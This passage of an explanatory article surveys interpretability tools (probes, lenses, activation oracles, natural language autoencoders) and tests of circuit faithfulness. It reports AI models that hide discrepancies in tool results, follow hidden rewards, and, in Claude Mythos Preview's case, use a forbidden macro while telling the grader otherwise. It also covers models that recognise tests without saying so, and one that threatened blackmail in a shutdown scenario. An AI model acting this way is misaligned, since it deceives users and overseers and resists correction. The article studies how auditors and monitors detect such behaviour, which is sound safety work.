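
p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is close to 1 when the property is present and close to 0 when it is absent. Take the invented network from the previous section, which stores three facts about an applicant in two activations. A probe for late payments would learn weights along (−0.5, 0.87), the direction that the network itself uses for that fact.

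A trained probe takes almost no compute to run. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking in real time. Reward hacking means earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task.

A probe detects only what its makers thought to look for, and they need examples with known answers to train it. A high reading shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not be using it.

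### Reading activations through a lens

A lens, as *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) loosely defines it, is anything that turns activations into output that people can partly interpret, usually a ranking of tokens. Researchers can use a lens without choosing a question in advance.

The oldest of these, the logit lens, applies the model's last step to the activations of a middle layer, skipping the layers in between. In that step, the model normally multiplies its final activations by a fixed matrix W_U to give every token in the vocabulary a score, which it uses to choose the next token. The logit lens works only where the middle layer represents concepts in the same way as the last one, and in early layers the result is usually gibberish.

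*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It adds a translation matrix J for each layer ℓ:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

The derivative measures how much the final activations at token t′ change when the activations at layer ℓ and token t change slightly. The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions t and every position t′ from t onwards. Norm is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

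Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" as (1, 0), while the last layer uses (0, 1) for "spider" and (1, 0) for "Monday". The logit lens would decode the middle layer's (1, 0) as "Monday". If the later layers swap the two numbers, J swaps them too, and the J-lens gives "spider". An activation may promote a word on one prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt. Averaging over many prompts leaves the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

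In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" partway through the layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". Replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer to "6". This change shows that the model used the pattern, which the J-lens reading alone could not show.

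The lens also misses a great deal. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the patterns it detects account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Anthropic gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in these patterns. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it must also have represented the language elsewhere. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, likewise distinguishes the patterns the lens detects from the model's actual working space, which those patterns only approximate.

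Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some of the noise comes from the averaging, because certain token positions contribute very noisy derivatives. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a matrix to each, and combines the matrices with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

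### Asking questions about activations

A ranked list containing "fake", "leverage" and "threat" is open to many interpretations. *LatentQA* describes how to get sentences instead, by training a language model, called the decoder, to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The training data come from situations where the researchers know the answer. For example, they instruct a model to bring up quantum mechanics, record its activations, and pair them with a question about what the model will discuss. The decoder receives the activations and the question and learns to give the answer.

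*Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this to a wider range of training tasks and finds that the variety improves the decoders, which it calls activation oracles. These could recover facts and harmful tendencies that developers had trained into a model, even when the model's input text contained no trace of them. The oracles had not been trained on activations from models modified in this way.

Activation oracles are far from reliable, however. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested whether oracles could name a word that a model was keeping secret. They succeeded between 28 and 53 per cent of the time, depending on the model, when using the best of the three layers on which each oracle was trained. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training on activations from such models can even give oracles blind spots for particular concepts,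 a serious fault in a tool for finding hidden information.

The question itself can also influence the answer. Asking an oracle whether a model regards a user as Russian, for example, already suggests that "yes" is plausible. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) addresses one such effect by asking whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asking again with the options reversed and averaging the results.

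### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, resembles the sparse autoencoders described earlier, but in place of a list of feature strengths it has a piece of text. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Each round of training goes as follows:

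1. Run the model under study on ordinary text and record its activations h at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Insert h into the verbaliser's prompt in place of a token, and let it write an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which has access to neither h nor the original text, and let it produce an estimate of h.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to bring its estimate closer to h, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write explanations that led to good estimates.

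Both models therefore train on the same reconstruction error:

L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations have a mean squared distance of 0.50 from their average, and reconstructions miss them by 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

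An unmodified copy of a language model writes nonsense when given an activation in its prompt, so the researchers first train both models on example descriptions. They get these by showing Claude Opus 4.5 a piece of text and asking it to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where the text stops. The verbaliser learns to produce the descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This brings the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the verbaliser's starting behaviour helps keep the text readable.

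The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even meaningful. It compares one list of numbers with another, so the explanation only has to carry enough information from one model to the other. If the verbaliser wrote "Tuesday" whenever the activations represented deception, and the reconstructor learned this code, the loss would be just as low. The initial training makes such a code less likely, but its descriptions are Opus 4.5's guesses about another model's processing, so the verbaliser begins by learning to sound plausible.

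To look for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information must lie in the ordinary meaning of the text. But the meaning of a false statement may also help the reconstructor. If a text concerns a Korean dynasty, naming the wrong king from that dynasty still points to roughly the right activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) raises a related problem, which is that the reconstruction score applies to the whole explanation, while a reader usually wants to know whether a particular claim in it is correct.

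### A tool result that the model ignored

While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes disregarded surprising tool outputs. In one test, a user gave it a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code-execution tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. In the system prompt, they told the model that the user could not see tool outputs, but that it should report results accurately. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

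The answer was right, but the user would have wrongly believed it came from the tool. The output alone doesn't show whether the model misread the tool's result, or noticed the error and decided to conceal it, or never depended on the tool at all.

The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and later returned to this stored answer. They also mentioned deception and something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

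They checked this account with an attribution graph. Features for "ends with 91" were active from the original problem onwards, as expected if the model had calculated the answer early. When it produced its final answer, the model attended to the tool's 492, but more strongly to its own earlier result.

The graph confirms that the model had its own answer and preferred it to the tool's, but not whether the model knowingly concealed the conflict. That part of the diagnosis rests on the NLA, particularly on the lack of references to deception at earlier tokens, which is weak evidence because an NLA can omit things. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attended more to its own answer, which an engineer trying to make the model report tool results honestly would want to know. Still, the NLA gave the researchers a specific hypothesis to test with a slower method, which is how they recommend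 using it.

### Which claims to believe

NLA explanations often contain confabulations. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, one explanation included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims from NLA explanations and compare them with the original texts. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about specifics such as names and quotations. One explanation incorrectly described a text about Korean historical records as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source. Claims that also appeared in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy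 to identify individual errors.

These patterns give users some practical rules, such as trusting themes over details. But all the evidence for these rules comes from claims about the input text, because people can check those. Users usually read an NLA to learn about the model's reasoning, where they have no text to compare with. Repetition across tokens may also be weaker evidence that a claim about reasoning is true. Neighbouring activations are often similar, so a verbaliser with a fixed tendency to mention deception could repeat the same mistake at every token.

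It is unclear whether more training makes confabulation worse. The rate stayed roughly flat in the Claude NLAs, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) found that it grew in the open models Qwen, Gemma and Apertus. The paper attributes part of the problem to rewarding a single best guess. This reward treats two explanations as equally good if they lead to the same best guess and the same expected error, even when they describe different ranges of possible activations. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards explanations for describing the whole range. It slowed the growth of confabulation while keeping the gains in useful information.

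In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by extending the method, for example by letting an NLA use several layers and tokens together. They tested NLAs on practical tasks, such as working out whether a hint had misled a model or catching a fabrication the model had not admitted. Scores on every task rose early in training, but some could fall with longer training, so a better reconstruction score does not guarantee that an NLA is more useful to investigators.

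### Changing the model by editing its explanation

If an explanation describes something that the model uses, changing the description should change what the model does. At the end of the couplet's first line, the NLA's explanation for Opus 4.6 referred repeatedly to a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited it, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They put both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the resulting activations:

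Δ = reconstructor(edited text) − reconstructor(original text)

They then scaled Δ and added it to the model's activations at the line break. Adding a chosen direction to activations is called steering. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

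A rate of one half is well above chance, since a couplet about a carrot rarely ends with the word "mouse". But a direction built from text full of that word might make the model more likely to write it even if it had not planned a rhyme.

Another experiment avoids this objection. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanations and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction, although the edit did not specify which kind of number to choose. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce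 it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and developers mostly detect it by reading what the model writes. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that the engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its reasoning did not mention a test. But the NLA's explanations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

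Nobody can directly verify how the model interpreted the situation, so the researchers checked whether the NLA's explanations changed when they should. They sampled 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts, and a grader model examined the explanation for each token. If any of the 50 explanations referred to a test, they counted the transcript as showing awareness of being tested. Two researchers reviewed 186 of the grader's verdicts by hand and agreed with 97 per cent.

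They then varied the situation in three ways:

- **Tests and real use.** The rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it was 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. In real conversations on Claude.ai it was below 1 per cent.
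- **Steering.** The researchers built a direction from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and a similar prompt without that statement. Adding this direction raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. A multiple-choice chemistry problem, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

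The steering result shows that the NLA can read a direction associated with testing, but the researchers had added that direction to the activations. Comparing tests with real use avoids this problem, although the two differ in many other ways. The comparison using rewritten prompts is the best controlled of the three because the task stays the same, but its results were the least clear. Together, the three results make a good case that the readings track evaluation awareness, since an NLA that merely invented references to tests should not produce fewer of them for realistic prompts.

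The percentages themselves mean much less. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test at one token in a thousand, about 5 per cent of transcripts would count as aware, because it explains 50 tokens in each (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than a reader of the model's own words did, and even its explanations for tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion did not mention that suspicion.

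Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object to the simpler method of asking the model afterwards whether the scenario was a test. They argue that the question could lead the model to a conclusion it had not drawn while acting, and that a deceptive model might lie.

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour as a result. Anthropic used the J-lens to investigate this in another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never resorted to blackmail in this scenario. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns for these words and related ones, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended in part on recognising that the situation was staged.

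### Audits and monitoring

Developers can use these tools to investigate a model before release or to monitor it in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the first use on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 deliberately trained to exploit supposed flaws in the software that scores answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the software gave such recipes higher scores. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind dozens of these habits without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA and in fewer than 3 per cent without one, even with other interpretability tools.

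The NLA in this experiment started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have drawn partly on knowledge in its own weights and not only on the activations. That possibility weakens the result as evidence that the explanations are faithful, though it need not matter to an auditor looking for a lead. The choice of layer also mattered, because an NLA trained on a later layer did not reveal the motive.

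Anthropic has also used NLAs in real audits. They helped find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian and other languages. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a type of code that its instructions had forbidden, and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The NLA explanations described this line as a way to mislead the task's grader, though the model had not mentioned any such aim in its output.

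Monitoring a model in use is harder because NLAs require so much computation. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a longer transcript. A probe or lens needs only a few multiplications per activation, but it gives a much cruder description.

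Lindsey says one of his team's current priorities is monitoring models for misbehaviour that they do not put into words. NLAs alone are not reliable enough for this, and Anthropic tries to confirm their findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. NLAs confabulate, and they may also miss information that a model cannot express in language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger, even though mechanistic methods can detect it.

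Even a fairly accurate monitor raises many false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 bad ones and flag 9,999 innocent ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, so someone would have to check each alarm by other means before acting on it.

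## How faithfulness is tested, and what it costs in readability

An explanation cannot be checked directly against the model's true reason, because that reason is not recorded. The weights and activations determine the output but do not single out a reason for it. Reasons written by people cannot be used as the standard either. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that these show what a model should have relied on, whereas an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes.

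Every test of faithfulness is therefore indirect, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use. The first is that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way. This is false for the two loan models that give identical scores by different calculations. The second is that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs has reasoned similarly about them. The third is that each part of the input contributes independently. This is false for the first loan applicant, whose late payment counts only because of her address. If an explanation fails a test, either the explanation or the assumption behind the test may be wrong.

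### Removing what the explanation names

If an explanation names the words that decided an answer, deleting those words should change the answer, and keeping only those words should preserve it. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, turns this into two measures:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here x is the text, r is the set of words identified in the explanation, and m is the probability the model assigns to its original answer. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, sufficiency close to zero. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the words in r made the model more confident in its original answer.

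The measures distinguish the two letters to the first loan applicant. The table uses her score instead of a probability and replaces removed entries with the same values as before (a debt ratio of 0.10, no late payments and an address outside the marked district).

| Reason given | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
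| Debts | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The address does not reach a perfect sufficiency of 0 because the late payment added the remaining 0.5.

Many methods score every word instead of selecting a few. For these, *ERASER* removes the highest-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and averages the results. It also reports results for a random ranking. This comparison matters because a text with words missing is unlike the texts the model trained on, and that alone may lower the model's confidence.

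### Testing a circuit

Researchers apply the same logic inside the network. A circuit is a part of a network that they believe performs a particular task. To test it, they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the performance remains:

share kept = F(circuit alone) / F(full model)

If the full model scores 4.0 on the task and the circuit alone scores 3.5, the circuit recovers a 0.875 share of the model's performance. Researchers can also ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the network intact, which should destroy the performance if the circuit is necessary.

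The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studies GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". Its attention modules consist of heads, which each move information separately. In the proposed circuit, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name. The researchers measured how far the score for the right name exceeded the score for the wrong one. This gap averaged 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of it.

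Such a figure depends on what replaces the ablated activations. Researchers may use zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from some other input. The second loan applicant had activations of 0.9 for h₁ and 0.5 for h₂, which made a score of 1.4. Suppose someone claims that h₁ alone explains his refusal and tests this by ablating h₂:

| Replacement for h₂ | Score | Share kept | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
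| Zero | 0.9 | 64% | Approve |
| An assumed average of 0.8 | 1.7 | 121% | Refuse |
| The first applicant's 2.5 | 3.4 | 243% | Refuse |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested published circuits and found their faithfulness scores highly sensitive to details of the testing procedure. They also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that leaving intact every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, instead of only those in the circuit, raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

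A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If a head only detects that a name has occurred twice, its activation from another sentence with a repeated name should work just as well. Miller and colleagues note that the test is often impractical because the number of paths to test grows exponentially with the number of layers.

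### When two parts do the same job

Suppose parts A and B of a network can each produce a score of 5, and the output is the larger of the two.

| Ablated | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| A | 5 |
| B | 5 |
| A and B | 0 |

If two parts of a model, A and B, can each do the same job alone, a researcher who ablates them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. A circuit containing only A will keep 100 per cent of the performance, although it leaves out half of the mechanism.

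The same thing can happen with inputs. A third loan applicant has a debt ratio of 0.45, three late payments and an address in the marked district, which gives a score of 4.4. With a different address he would score 1.4, and with a debt ratio of 0.10 he would score 3.7, so the model would still refuse him after either change alone. With both changes he would score 0.7 and get the loan, but a lender that tests one change at a time may tell him that neither his address nor his debts decided the outcome.

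GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When the researchers ablated all the name movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads did the copying instead. They suspect the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

To detect missing parts, *Interpretability in the Wild* ablates the same set of parts K from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compares what is left:

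incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the example above, if C contains only A and K is also A, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 5, so the incompleteness is 5. There are too many possible sets to try them all. For the name-completion circuit, random sets and whole groups of heads gave low incompleteness, but a search that built up the worst set one head at a time reached 3.09, most of the model's original score of 3.56. The circuit therefore leaves out much of what the model can still use when some heads are removed, although it reproduces normal performance fairly well.

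Researchers can also switch parts on. If they activate A on an input where A and B are both inactive, the score rises to 5, which a circuit containing only B cannot explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves for a small example that such interventions leave "A and B" as the only correct answer. In a large network, however, two parts may substitute for each other only on some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which combinations to try.

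### Several circuits that pass the same test

Redundancy also allows different explanations to pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, had learned to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. Eighty-five circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. For each circuit, there were on average about 536 consistent ways to interpret its units as logic gates such as AND and OR.

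The median number of explanations rose from 38 for networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 for those with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that all these networks are toys compared with language models.

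Makou and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in real, though small, language models. They tested five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, on a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must continue with D. They ran an automated circuit search 75 times, using common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, which would normally suggest different mechanisms, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance.

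Researchers concluded that the different circuits found by their search carried out the same computation. The search chooses among interchangeable connections, and small differences in the data can change which ones it picks. A reader can therefore trust the general account of what the model computes more than any particular arrow in the circuit diagram. Repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs gives a more stable diagram.

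The size of a circuit's components also affects what we can learn from it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were similar across examples of the same task, but also overlapped heavily between tasks, because they contained largely the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

Méloux and colleagues consider the argument that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This argument is good for someone who only wants to forecast outputs but weaker for an engineer planning a repair, because two explanations can fit every test so far and still imply different results for the repair. Setting the district's weight to zero in a single formula repaired only one of the two equivalent loan models. An engineer can work without a unique explanation as long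 as the remaining candidates imply the same result for the planned repair.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from AI research. Input attributions, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

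Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) described an early check for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly influenced a decision. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether the maps changed. Maps made from plain gradients did change. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map even after every layer was randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and needs no training.

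Looking at a saliency map was a poor way to tell whether it depended on what the network had learned. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird remained visible in the Integrated Gradients map, even though its pattern of positive and negative values no longer correlated with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which forced the networks to memorise arbitrary answers. Some maps from these networks would still have looked reasonable to an analyst.

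*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome depends on the images. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. When a picture contains only one object, any map that outlines it looks right. The 2018 result is good evidence that Guided Backpropagation could not be trusted on ordinary photographs, but it does not show that the method never reflects the model.

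*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a statistical version of the check. The researcher applies the same method to B randomised networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

A small p means the result is unlikely to come from a random network. Twenty random networks are enough to reach p = 1/21, or about 0.048.

One experiment used probes to predict whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than chance at every layer, but not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. Probes can succeed on a random network because the words of the review already carry much of the information, and random layers preserve some of it. The probes' accuracy is therefore not evidence that BERT computes sentiment, although it may do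 so. Probes for parts of speech did perform better on BERT's middle layers than on the randomised versions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the fixes for these failures so far are themselves statistical controls, such as random baselines, which researchers could apply everywhere. This is its reply to anyone who thinks the failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. Choosing the simplest explanation that fits often helps, but it can't decide between A and B in the example above, which are equally simple. Beating a random network is also a weak test, as the same paper says, because a circuit missing half of its mechanism can easily pass.

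### Planting a known mechanism

In some tests, such as the one using images with several objects, the experimenter knows the right answer in advance. The LIME paper describes a similar test with classifiers that used only ten words, and the hint test adds a known influence to a prompt.

Makou and colleagues found no separate mechanisms for common and rare tokens, so they checked whether their method could detect different mechanisms that they had planted themselves. They trained small transformers on an artificial task in which one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "ignore the prompt and use a memorised pair". In six of the trained models, they confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the circuit search then found this difference.

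The ablation step was necessary because a network trained on a rule may not implement it in the expected way. Planted mechanisms also tend to be simpler than those a large model learns on its own, so a method that finds planted mechanisms may still miss the more complex ones.

### Five dimensions of evaluation

Since each test can mislead, Barez and colleagues propose evaluating mechanistic explanations along five dimensions.

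| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the named parts account for? | Share of inputs on which ablating them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between repeated runs, or between paraphrases of a prompt |
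| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Loss of performance when researchers ablate them, compared with random parts of the same size |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Improvement in people's predictions of what the model will do |

They want researchers to report all five, including failures, because publications often show only favourable examples and measures. They concede that other measures could serve as well, that pass marks are somewhat arbitrary, and that a full evaluation may be too expensive for large studies. The measures also have the problems described above. For instance, A and B would each score zero for necessity, although the network needs at least one of them.

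Adding parts to a circuit makes it a more complete explanation but also makes it harder to read. Studies of human reasoning suggest that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and a user who doesn't know which cases those are cannot rely on it. She concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly.

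Rudin's main example is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple model that included race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. She objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that doesn't, and the match doesn't show how COMPAS calculated them.

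COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per defendant. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, over half of all forms will contain an error. Rudin describes a model with three rules that predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS does, using only age and the number of past crimes. A judge using this model could easily see that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, but that is not obvious to the judge.

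Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, readable models need not be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful entries such as a loan form. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Reading the models brought a larger gain, because it exposed errors in the data that her team could then correct.

Her argument that explanations must be wrong assumes that an explanation is a second model that imitates the first across all inputs. But the refused applicant asked about one decision, and "the same application from another district would have succeeded" is completely faithful to the loan model on that question. It leaves out most of the model, but nothing in it is false.

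The reply is most convincing for claims that someone can check by running the model, as with the address. It is less convincing for claims about a circuit, because the result may depend on the ablation method and a different circuit may pass the same tests. Rudin's worry about the unknown tenth still applies to those claims. A model designed to be readable avoids most of this checking, but not all. Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers had regarded attention as inherently interpretable, because it shows how much weight a model gives each word, until tests cast doubt on whether those weights explain the model's decisions.

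Rudin's case for readable models is strong for loan and bail decisions made from a short form. A lender that prefers a network nobody can read should first have to show that a readable model does noticeably worse. The argument does not extend to tasks such as writing software, which no short list of rules can do.

### Networks trained to be readable

An intermediate option is to train language models to have simpler circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

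The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. They looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each task to a set standard. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted text equally well. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely reduced performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

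One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and uses a high average to detect that one list is inside another. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to use too few closing brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than showing that a circuit keeps a high share of the model's performance,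 because the circuit led to a correct prediction about inputs outside the original tests.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and looks for the meaning of single weights. It finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models, but not in dense ones.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, and they do not expect the method to produce readable models at the frontier. Making a model of fixed size sparser makes it more readable but less capable. Larger models achieve a better balance between the two, but the researchers had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even in the small models, the circuits for harder tasks were not fully clean, and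 each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day to interpret.

The researchers also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one, then translated the change into the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and the dense model had only four layers.

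## Correcting a decision by changing weights or activations

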